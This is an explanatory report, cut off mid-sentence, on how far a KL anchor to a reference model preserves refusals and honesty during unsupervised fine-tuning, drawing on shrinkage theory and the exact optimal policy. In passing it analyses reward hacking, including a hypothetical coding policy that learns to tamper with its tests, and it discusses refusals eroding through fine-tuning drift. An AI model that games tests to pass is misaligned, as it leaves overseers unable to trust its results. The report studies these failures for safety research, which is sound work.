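# How much a reference-model anchor protects alignment properties during unsupervised fine-tuning

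## What are a reference-model anchor and unsupervised fine-tuning?

A language model is a program that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce a response, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over responses, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning.

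Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text, and fine-tuning is any further training that starts from the result. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the usual methods into instruction tuning, which imitates example answers; preference tuning, which rewards the answers people prefer; and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. These methods give the model habits its developers intended, such as declining to help build a weapon. Training it again for another purpose can weaken those habits. A reference-model anchor is a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and developers commonly rely on it as a safeguard.

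### The objective

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x. If training maximises the average reward and nothing else, the policy goes wherever the reward is high, including places nobody intended. The anchored version keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and trains the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

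where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference model and KL is a measure of how far apart the two are. The penalty coefficient β sets the exchange rate. At β = 0.1, one unit of divergence cancels a tenth of a unit of reward. A large β pins the policy near its starting point, and β = 0 removes the anchor. The objective has an exact best solution, the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward over β.

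KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence of P from Q compares the probabilities that the two distributions give each outcome. It is the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, averaged over outcomes using P's probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

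The order of P and Q matters, which is why KL is not a true distance. Reverse KL puts the trained model first and averages over its outputs; this is the direction in the objective above. Forward KL puts the reference model first and averages over the reference model's outputs. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain dangerous request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and training moves it to 50–50. Then

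- reverse KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats
- forward KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

The gap between the two directions grows when training pushes a behaviour to an extreme:

| Trained model refuses | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.11 | infinite |
| 0% | 2.30 | infinite |

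*Regularization*, a chapter by Lambert in the same book, explains that reverse KL heavily penalizes the new model for putting probability where the reference had little, while forward KL penalizes it for abandoning something the reference did often. Under reverse KL, abandoning a behaviour brings a large penalty only if whatever replaces it was rare in the reference model. In the bottom row, the model no longer ever refuses this prompt, and the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.23 units of reward.

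### Measuring the penalty from sampled tokens

The sum in the definition runs over infinitely many possible responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that exact computation is infeasible for neural language models, so practitioners estimate the divergence from samples. The trained model writes a response, and both models score it token by token. For each token, the code subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's. The sum of these differences is a one-sample estimate of the KL.

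For a three-token response, the trained model might assign the tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, while the reference model assigns them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The log-ratios are 0.18, 0.69 and −0.12, which add up to 0.76 before rounding. Multiplying the probabilities first gives the same result, because the whole response has probability 0.192 under the trained model and 0.09 under the reference model, and the logarithm of that ratio is also 0.76.

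Per-token divergences add up to the divergence of the whole response because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Given the text so far, the average log-ratio at each position is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The divergences add up this way as long as the trained model wrote the text.

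Because drift adds up across tokens, 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. Some papers report the per-token figure and others report the total, which can be a thousand times larger.

Estimates from individual samples are noisy. The third token above contributed a negative amount, and a whole estimate can also be negative, though the true KL never is. A common fix, due to John Schulman, adds a correction term that averages to zero and keeps every sample's estimate at or above zero. However, Amini and colleagues found that the variance of this corrected estimate can grow without bound. Their own estimator samples the text but computes the KL over the full vocabulary at each position, and they prove that its variance is never higher than the plain method's.

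According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, while training code spreads the KL penalty across the tokens.

### Why researchers introduced it

Anchoring a sequence generator to a frozen copy of itself predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, then improved it by reinforcement learning on hand-written rules of music theory, without human labels. Because the rules were an incomplete account of good music, the researchers penalised divergence from a frozen copy of the original network to keep what it had learned from real songs. When they trained on the rules alone, the notes ended up about as probable under the frozen copy as notes picked at random. With the anchor, the melodies stayed more probable,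 and in two of the three variants they also broke fewer rules, with repeated notes falling from 63% to almost none.

Their second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, was less successful. The policy learned to score well by repeating a single nitrogen atom or writing a long chain of carbons, and Jaques and colleagues had to add rules against both. Even then, the anchored network favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Part of their explanation is that carbon was already highly likely under the frozen copy. This type of anchor penalises outputs that the frozen copy rates as improbable, and long carbon chains were not improbable enough for the penalty to prevent them.

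Three years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. People provided labels by choosing the best of four continuations. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then maximised the predicted score minus β times the log-ratio. The paper gives three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied. It keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it also helps define the task, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to supply coherence and relevance.

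In samples published by Ziegler and colleagues, a model rewarded for positive sentiment without the anchor penalty wrote strings of exclamation marks and "easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a simple bonus for variety produced a different kind of incoherent text.

They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different divergences, which is still a problem for anyone setting β. For some experiments they therefore picked a target divergence, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% at each step until the policy settled there. This is close to a KL budget, which sets a fixed limit on total divergence instead of penalizing it. Ten nats over a 24-token continuation is about 0.4 nats per token. That allows a lot of change, since the model in the refusal example stopped refusing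 altogether at less than a quarter of that divergence.

In one accident from that project, a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, but the model was still pulled toward natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model, now trained to seek low ratings, learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The result, in the paper's words, was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The reference model, GPT-2, hadn't been trained to refuse anything, so the anchor had no refusal habit to preserve, and we can't tell from this case whether it would have preserved one. The case does show that fluent text under a working anchor is not evidence of good behaviour.

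Both projects used the penalty to keep outputs coherent and to limit the damage from a flawed reward, not to preserve honesty or refusals. Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularisation in preference training as of 2026, but it is becoming less common in other kinds of training. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert reports that the recipes behind the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty to a reference model. In Lambert's own work on an agent that operates a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. The stated reason for the shift is that rewards from checked answers are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

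### Training without labels

That reasoning does not carry over to unsupervised fine-tuning, where nobody labels the data and nothing checks the answers. This method is appealing because new or specialised domains may have neither labelled data nor a reliable checker, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The training signal can come from three main sources.

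The simplest way to fine-tune a model on unlabelled text is to continue pretraining, so that it learns to predict the next token of new documents. Reinforcement learning can also use unlabelled text. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) describes methods that reward a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token.

**Majority-vote training** treats a model's most common answer to a question as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to each question and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common final answer and 0 to the rest. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 40.2% correct on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper's stated objective is expected reward alone, with no anchor. An analysis by He and colleagues uses the same reward with a KL penalty, so a method described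 as majority-vote training may or may not include an anchor.

The training signal can come from the model's own confidence or coherence. Confidence rewards are higher when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. Coherence methods evaluate many questions together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, subject to simple logical rules (two different answers to one problem can't both be true). The model is then fine-tuned on those labels. The search scores labels on predictability and logical consistency, neither of which measures distance from a reference model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence more generally, as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviour across all contexts.

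He et al. also count rewards from compilers and proof checkers as unsupervised, because no human supplies a label. The narrower sense of the term excludes these methods, because a program checks the answer.

Most of these signals carry no information about alignment. A vote on the answer to a geometry problem doesn't measure whether the model still refuses to help a poisoner. In anchored training of this kind, the reference model is the only part of the objective that reflects the old refusals. Coherence can be an exception when the model is asked about values. Wen and colleagues had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. A separate reward model rated that assistant about the same on average as one trained from human labels, but higher on safety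 and chat and lower on mathematics and code.

### What developers want to keep

An alignment property is a measurable tendency that developers want to survive further training. The easiest to measure is refusal rate, the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that the model declines. Honesty is harder to measure, and a common stand-in is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as which cities get less rain than Boston. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, but a model can be wrong without being dishonest. A third property is the absence of harmful advice in response to ordinary questions. Testers make harmless requests for help with money or a quarrel at home, and a grader counts the answers that would hurt someone who followed them.

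All three are averages over the policy's responses to some set of prompts, usually not the ones used in training. The KL penalty is also an average, but over the training prompts, and it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. A nat of divergence from losing a refusal adds as much to the penalty as a nat from a change of tone. This report examines which of these properties, if any, the penalty preserves.

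## What does shrinkage theory say about pulling a model toward its starting point?

Shrinkage means pulling a statistical estimate toward a fixed point. This biases the estimate toward that point but makes it vary less from one dataset to the next, and the theory gives exact conditions under which the lower variance outweighs the added bias. Those conditions hold only partly for an anchored language model, and they fail worst when the training signal comes from the model itself.

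### The James–Stein estimator

Take N unknown numbers and measure each one once, with independent normal noise of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each number is its own measurement. That estimate has an expected squared error of 1, so the total over all the numbers is N. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a better rule. Choose any fixed point a, with one value per coordinate, before seeing the data, and estimate

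μ̂ᵢ = aᵢ + (1 − (N − 2)/S) × (zᵢ − aᵢ), where S = Σ (zᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is the i-th measurement and S is the squared distance from the measurements to a. The rule moves every measurement toward a by the same proportion. A textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, proves for a = 0 that if N is at least 3, the total expected squared error is below N whatever the true values are. Shifting the origin extends the proof to any other point.

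The rule works because noise tends to push the measurements away from a. On average, S exceeds the true squared distance by N, and shrinking corrects for some of that excess. The reduction in total error is exactly (N − 2)² times the average of 1/S. It is always positive and is largest when the true values are close to a. With ten numbers whose true values are exactly at a, the total error falls from 10 to 2. If the true values are very far from a, S is huge, the factor is almost 1 and the rule changes little.

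The gains can be large in practice. The chapter uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players early in the 1970 season to predict their averages over the rest of it. Shrinking toward the group's mean (a variant that needs at least four numbers) cut the total squared error to 28% of what the raw averages gave. It barely improved the prediction for the best hitter, Roberto Clemente. His early average of .400 was .054 above his average over the rest of the season, .346, and the shrunken prediction of .294 was .052 below it.

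The theorem allows this because it covers the total error, not the error in each coordinate. Suppose there are ten coordinates with unit noise, and the true values of nine lie exactly at the anchor while the tenth lies 6 away. The average of S is then 10 + 36 = 46, which suggests a shrink factor of 1 − 8/46, or about 0.83. Each coordinate at the anchor has a mean squared error of about 0.83², because its only error is the reduced noise. The tenth coordinate has the same reduced noise, plus a bias of 0.17 × 6, or just over 1.

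| Expected squared error | No shrinkage | Fixed factor of 0.83 | James–Stein rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine at the anchor | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| The one 6 away | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Total | 10 | 7.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is worse than the middle one because the real rule estimates its factor from noisy data. A simulation in the chapter has the same pattern. With nine true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and an outlier at 4, the total error fell from 10.12 to 8.13 while the outlier's error rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

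A guarantee about total error gives little assurance to a developer who cares about one particular behaviour. The pull helps wherever the starting point was already right, but it holds back any coordinate that needed to move. Protecting an individual value takes a rule about that value, such as the one the chapter describes, which caps how far shrinkage may move any single estimate from its own measurement. With a cap of one standard deviation, Clemente's prediction becomes .334, and the rule loses only about 10% of the overall advantage.

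The result for "any fixed point" also depends on computing the James–Stein factor from the data, which weakens the pull when the anchor is far from the measurements. A fixed factor does not adjust in this way. If the tenth value in the example were 20 from the anchor instead of 6, the fixed factor of 0.83 would give a total error of about 19, nearly twice the error of not shrinking, while the James–Stein rule would keep it under 10. A KL penalty with a constant β is closer to the fixed factor. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold the divergence at a target is even less like James–Stein, because it raises β when the reward pulls the policy further away.

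Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, show the same danger for probabilities. They estimated the frequencies of 1,000 possible outcomes from samples of between 10 and 10,000. A simple fix for small samples is to add a constant, such as 1, to every count, which pulls the estimate toward the uniform distribution. This did very well when the true frequencies were fairly even, but it did worse than the raw counts when a few outcomes held nearly all the probability. Setting the strength of the pull from the data worked well in all four of their settings. These methods take an ordinary average of the observed and target probabilities. Erb (2022), in *Power Transformations of Relative Count Data as a Shrinkage Problem*, works out a version with a geometric average. This is closer to a KL penalty, because the best policy under that penalty multiplies the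 reference probabilities by a factor.

*Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) finds that shrinking toward a target closer to the true values brings less bias and bigger gains, and that even a wrong target can beat no shrinkage if the strength of the pull suits it. This suggests that an anchor's usefulness depends on how close the reference model is to the desired behaviour, and on whether training adjusts the pull to match that closeness.

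### Ridge regression toward a starting point

The James–Stein rule applies one multiplier to every coordinate. Ridge regression, as *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) points out in comparing the two, can treat each direction separately. In its usual form it fits a linear model while penalising large weights, which pulls them toward zero. Van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, pull toward an earlier estimate w₀ instead. They choose the weights w that minimise

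‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w − w₀‖²

where X holds the inputs, y the observed responses, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

A rotation of the weights separates this into independent one-dimensional problems. In each direction, let b be the value that fits the data best, a the starting value, and s the amount of information the data carry about that direction (how sharply the fit worsens as the weight moves away from b). The problem is to minimise s(w − b)² + λ(w − a)². Setting the slope to zero gives

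w = s/(s + λ) × b + λ/(s + λ) × a

Along each direction, the fitted weight is an average of its starting value and the value that best fits the data, weighted by the strength of the pull (λ) and how much information the data carry about that direction (s). With λ = 1, the weight moves 90% of the way from its starting value to the data's value when s = 9, 50% when s = 1, and about 9% when s = 0.1. When s = 0, the data carry no information about the direction, and the weight stays at its starting value.

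In Bayesian terms, the penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the true weights follow a normal distribution centred on w₀. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that, for a prior centred on zero, λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. The same ratio applies for any other centre. Choosing a large λ therefore amounts to assuming either that the data are very noisy or that the starting point is nearly right.

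Van Wieringen and Binder also study repeated updating, where each new estimate serves as the starting point for the next dataset. In their simplest case, where every dataset informs every direction equally, each round multiplies the remaining influence of the original starting point by λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, that influence halves each round, leaving about 3% after five rounds. But an error in the starting point can persist indefinitely in directions that none of the later datasets inform.

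This result is the theory's strongest support for using an anchor to preserve refusals. Geometry problems carry no information about refusals, so if refusals occupied their own directions, a ridge penalty would leave them unchanged, along with any bad habits stored the same way. This holds only if the penalty acts in every direction and refusals share no weights with geometry. Neither condition is safe to assume for a language model under a KL penalty.

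### Penalising distance from pretrained weights

Deep networks can use the ridge penalty directly. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, called their version L2-SP, where SP stands for starting point. It adds (α/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the training objective, where w₀ is the pretrained weights. In supervised experiments, they fine-tuned image classifiers on smaller labelled datasets after pretraining on ImageNet (everyday objects) or Places 365 (scenes). They compared L2-SP with ordinary weight decay, the common penalty that pulls weights toward zero.

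L2-SP raised accuracy on the new tasks, for example from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. It also preserved more accuracy on the original tasks. The table shows how many percentage points each network lost on its original task, from starting accuracies of 54.7% for Places 365 and 76.7% for ImageNet.

| New task | Weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher weights |
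|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

These differences are large, but the comparison with weight decay overstates the anchor's benefit, because weight decay pulls the weights away from their pretrained values and does some damage of its own. And the old skill here is classifying photographs, which is quite different from honesty or refusal.

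Li and colleagues compare L2-SP to Stein's shrinkage but acknowledge the limits of the analogy. Their proof that L2-SP yields a compromise between the pretrained weights and the best fit, direction by direction, relies on what they call highly simplifying assumptions. The loss has to be approximately quadratic, as it is in ridge regression. Shrinkage theory also measures error against the true parameters, and they concede that a deep network doesn't readily have any, since many different weight settings can produce the same behaviour. They suggest that a surface of weight settings derived from the pretrained network would probably be a better target than the pretrained weights alone.

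Researchers still use penalties on the weights. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models, which read both images and text, on a series of tasks with known answers. They penalised movement only in the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. This reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tried.

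The last column of the table uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a weight alters the network's output probabilities. This version penalises movement more heavily in the weights that the original task depends on most, rather than penalising all movement equally. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for learning several tasks in sequence. The Fisher version improves slightly on plain L2-SP in every row. Fisher information also connects these penalties to the KL penalty.

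### The KL penalty as a weighted ridge

A KL penalty applies to output probabilities rather than directly to weights. For small weight changes, though, it is approximately equivalent to a ridge penalty, whose form follows from a short derivation.

Let δ be the change in the weights since the reference model, and consider the divergence on a single prompt x. At δ = 0 the two models are identical and the divergence is zero. A divergence can never be negative, so zero is its minimum, and its slope there is zero in every direction. The first term that matters is therefore the quadratic one:

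KL on prompt x ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix for that prompt. To compute it, take the gradient of the log-probability of an output with respect to the weights, multiply the gradient by itself to form a matrix, and average over outputs drawn from the reference model. Training averages the penalty over prompts, so the matrices average as well:

average KL ≈ ½ δᵀF̄δ, where F̄ = Σ p(x)F(x)

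and p(x) is the share of training prompts that are x. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives this for forward KL and shows that the error grows with the cube of the step. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) reaches the same quadratic form for reverse KL, written in terms of the network's internal activations. Close to the reference model the two kinds of KL are thus interchangeable. The large differences between them appear only further out.

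The network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that, for a single token prediction, the leading term of the divergence is half the variance of the changes in those scores, with each token weighted by its reference probability. Raising every score by the same amount therefore adds no divergence, and slightly raising the score of a token the reference model almost never used adds almost none.

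According to the same paper, the quadratic approximation is local, and the true divergence can be larger or smaller than it. The refusal example from the previous section shows both cases. Suppose one weight sets the log-odds of refusing a request, and the probability of refusal starts at 90%. The Fisher information at that starting point is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Trained model refuses | Quadratic approximation (nats) | True reverse KL (nats) |
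|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 3.73 | 2.29 |

In the last row, the true penalty has nearly levelled off while the quadratic one is still climbing. A ridge penalty pulls harder the further a weight moves, whereas the reverse KL penalty hardly grows once a behaviour has almost gone.

Where the approximation holds, the per-direction formula from ridge regression applies with βf in place of the penalty λ. Here f is the Fisher information in a given direction, and s now measures how sharply the reward falls from its maximum in that direction. The weight moves a fraction s/(s + βf) of the way from its starting point to the value that maximizes the reward. Unlike λ, which is the same in every direction, βf varies by direction and depends on the training prompts.

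The penalty therefore has only a weak hold on a direction that affects behaviour only on rare prompts. The direction's Fisher information is its value on those prompts multiplied by their share of the training set. If the refusal weight above matters on one training prompt in 10,000, its f drops from 0.09 to 0.000009, and the pull on it is 10,000 times weaker than if every prompt were a harmful request. If the training set contains no such prompts, f is zero and the penalty doesn't hold the weight at all. The weight may still stay at its starting value because the reward doesn't push on it either, but the penalty won't counteract anything else that does, such as weight decay.

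In the Fisher version of L2-SP, Li and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the original task's data, so the penalty most strongly resisted changes to the parameters that the old skill was sensitive to. A standard KL anchor is computed on the new task's prompts, so it most strongly resists changes to the parameters that the new task is sensitive to. This mismatch is Luo and colleagues' central explanation for forgetting. In their experiments, a KL penalty computed on the current task did not reduce forgetting of earlier tasks, and it slowed learning of the current one. They conclude that such a penalty can serve as a proxy for forgetting only when the new and old prompts are similar enough.

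Shared weights make things worse, because optimising the reward can then change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose training changes two weights, by δ₁ and δ₂. The log-odds of a particular answer to a maths problem change by δ₁, and the log-odds of refusing a harmful request change by −3δ₁ + δ₂. All the training prompts are maths problems, and the reward favours a higher δ₁.

Suppose training ends with δ₁ = 0.5 and δ₂ = 0. If the probability of the maths answer started at 50%, it is now 62%, and the divergence on the training prompts is about 0.03 nats, which at β = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.003 units of reward. The refusal log-odds have fallen by 1.5, which lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 67%. Setting δ₂ to 1.5 would restore the rate to 90% without increasing the penalty, since δ₂ has no effect on maths, but no term in the objective rewards that change.

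The numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in a real network depends on how much the two behaviours overlap. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a theory of this overlap. It argues that fine-tuning inevitably degrades alignment under a stated geometric condition, part of which is that aligned behaviour is sensitive mainly to a small number of weight directions. In this account, the damage comes from second-order drift, in which the curvature of the training path can carry the weights into those directions even if the first steps avoid them. The paper also uses a measure of overlap to predict which fine-tuning tasks will do harm. If that holds up, the direction a model has moved is more informative than the distance, and a single KL figure measures only a kind of distance.

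### Noise and shared error

So far the trouble has been with where the penalty applies. Training without labels creates a different difficulty, in the signal itself.

The James–Stein theorem assumes that each measurement equals the truth plus independent normal noise with an average of zero. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, notes that the theorem is precise but narrow. Attempts to extend it to other kinds of noise, or to measures of loss other than total squared error, produced encouraging approximations but no equally firm guarantee. Violating independence may be less serious than violating the zero-average assumption. In a study of 6,033 genes, where the measurements were unlikely to be independent, Efron considers the estimates still valid to some degree. Self-generated labels, however, violate the assumption that the noise averages zero.

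To see the effect, let a training signal have a systematic error B as well as noise of variance 1, and let the anchor have an error E of its own. Shrinking toward the anchor with factor c gives an expected squared error of

(cB + (1 − c)E)² + c²

The first term is the systematic error, a blend of the signal's error B and the anchor's error E. The last term is the noise, which shrinkage always reduces. With B = 2 and no shrinkage, the total is 4 + 1 = 5. Shrinking halfway toward a correct anchor (E = 0) lowers the total to 1.25. Shrinking halfway toward an anchor with the same error as the signal (E = 2) lowers it only to 4.25, because the noise falls by three quarters but the systematic error stays the same, however strong the pull. More generally, if the two errors point the same way, no value of c can bring the systematic error below the smaller of them.

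A reward computed from the model's own answers comes close to the shared-error case, because the model that produces the labels at the start of training is the reference model. Suppose it gives the right answer to some problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. That wrong answer will win a vote over 64 samples, as in the method of Zuo and colleagues, well over nine times in ten. Taking more samples makes this outcome more certain, because voting removes sampling noise, which is also what shrinkage is good at removing. The majority-vote reward thus amplifies an existing tendency, moving the model from giving the wrong answer half the time to always giving it. The anchor can slow this move, but no value of β will lead the model to the right answer, because the wrong answer is the more likely one under both the vote and the reference model.

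Continued pretraining on new documents fits the theory better. Each next token comes from the document's writer, whose errors needn't match the model's. When the collection of text is small, an anchor may well reduce overfitting just as ridge regression does.

Even good labels don't always remove errors inherited from the starting point. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a toy network that starts with a partly correct list of relevant features and then trains on noisy labelled data. Pretraining affects the result only through the starting point, because there is no penalty for moving away from it. Under suitable conditions, training finds all the missing features and corrects those with the wrong sign before it picks up any new false ones. If training stops at that point, the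 only mistakes that can remain on the list are false features inherited from pretraining. Inherited mistakes are harder to remove when the model generates its own labels, because those mistakes helped produce the labels.

The same problem affects the choice of β. Statisticians usually set the strength of shrinkage by checking predictions against held-out data, as Hastie describes for λ. This works because the noise in the held-out data is independent of the noise in the training data. If the model also generated the held-out labels, they contain the same systematic error, and reproducing that error improves the score. The check would also tend to favour a weak anchor, because any pull away from the labels would count as a loss of accuracy. Van Wieringen and Binder faced a milder version of this problem, since tuning λ on the newest dataset alone could spoil the fit to all the earlier ones.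 They set a minimum λ, chosen to preserve the fit to the earlier data. An equivalent minimum for β would have to be based on measurements of the behaviour developers want to keep, such as refusal rates.

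## What does the best policy under a KL penalty keep from the reference model?

The ridge approximation covers small movements away from the reference model. If the policy can give any response any probability, the anchored objective also has an exact best solution, which holds for movements of any size. That solution shows which behaviours the penalty preserves perfectly and how much reward it takes to overturn the others.

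### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. As a sum over responses, the objective is

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Since r(y) is the same as β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution,

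π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π appears only in the last term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only best policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Ridge regression can be read in a similar way, with a prior over weights instead of responses. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also concede that the Bayesian view doesn't help much in choosing β.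 It also doesn't explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence in earlier experiments.

### What stays the same

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their relative odds. Suppose the reference model writes nine polite correct solutions for every rude one, and the reward checks only correctness. The ratio stays at nine to one whatever the value of β. Any other behaviour also stays as frequent as it was among responses that earn the same reward, because training moves probability only between reward levels.

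If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the best policy on that prompt is the reference model itself. For example, if every response to the harmful requests in the training set earned zero reward, the best policy would refuse those requests at the same rate as the reference model.

The best policy also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model. This guarantees little in practice, because a language model gives every token some probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives how far a rare response can rise when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its failures filtered out. The probability of each failed response falls to zero, and the reference probability of each successful one is divided by A, the share of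 the reference model's responses that succeed.

The density ratio is the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. However weak the anchor, this ratio can't exceed 1/A, where A is the reference model's chance of solving the problem. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, no response can more than double in probability, and the total KL divergence stays below 0.69 nats.

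The ceiling is much higher on hard problems. If only 1% of the reference model's responses to a coding task pass the tests, and all of those pass by tampering with the tests, the ceiling is a factor of 100. At a small β, the best policy then tampers nearly every time. The KL penalty for this is at most 4.6β because the reference model already tampers occasionally.

### How much reward overturns a habit

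Suppose the reference model answers a prompt carefully 90% of the time and recklessly 10% of the time, so the odds of a reckless answer are 1 to 9. If a reckless answer gets 1 more unit of reward than a careful one, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 that factor is about 7.4, so the odds become 7.4 to 9, which is a 45% chance of a reckless answer.

| β | Reckless answer earns 1 more | Equal rewards | Careful answer earns 1 more |
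|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 10% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 10% | 0.0005% |

*Probability of the reckless answer under the best policy*

The middle column doesn't depend on β, the anchor's strength. In the outer columns, the reward determines the direction of the change, and β determines only its size. Keeping the reckless answer below 20% when it has the higher reward would require a β above 1.23.

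Dymetman suggests choosing β by setting a target success rate and solving for the coefficient that produces it. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Training normally uses one β for every prompt, so the optimal policy's success rate varies with the reference model's. With β = 0.23, the optimal policy succeeds almost 99% of the time on a prompt where the reference model succeeds half the time.

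### When a safety score changes

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, apply the formula to safety. Give each response a safety score s between 0 and 1, and write w for exp(reward/β). The average safety under the optimum is the reference model's average of s × w divided by its average of w. Subtracting the original average safety leaves

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / mean of w

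where the covariance and the mean both run over the reference model's responses to the prompt. If safer responses tend to earn more, the covariance is positive and safety improves. If they tend to earn less, it declines. The proof groups responses into reasoning paths and assumes that each path has a fixed chance of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe, but the same algebra works for individual responses.

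With rewards of 0 and 1, the expression reduces to something easier to use:

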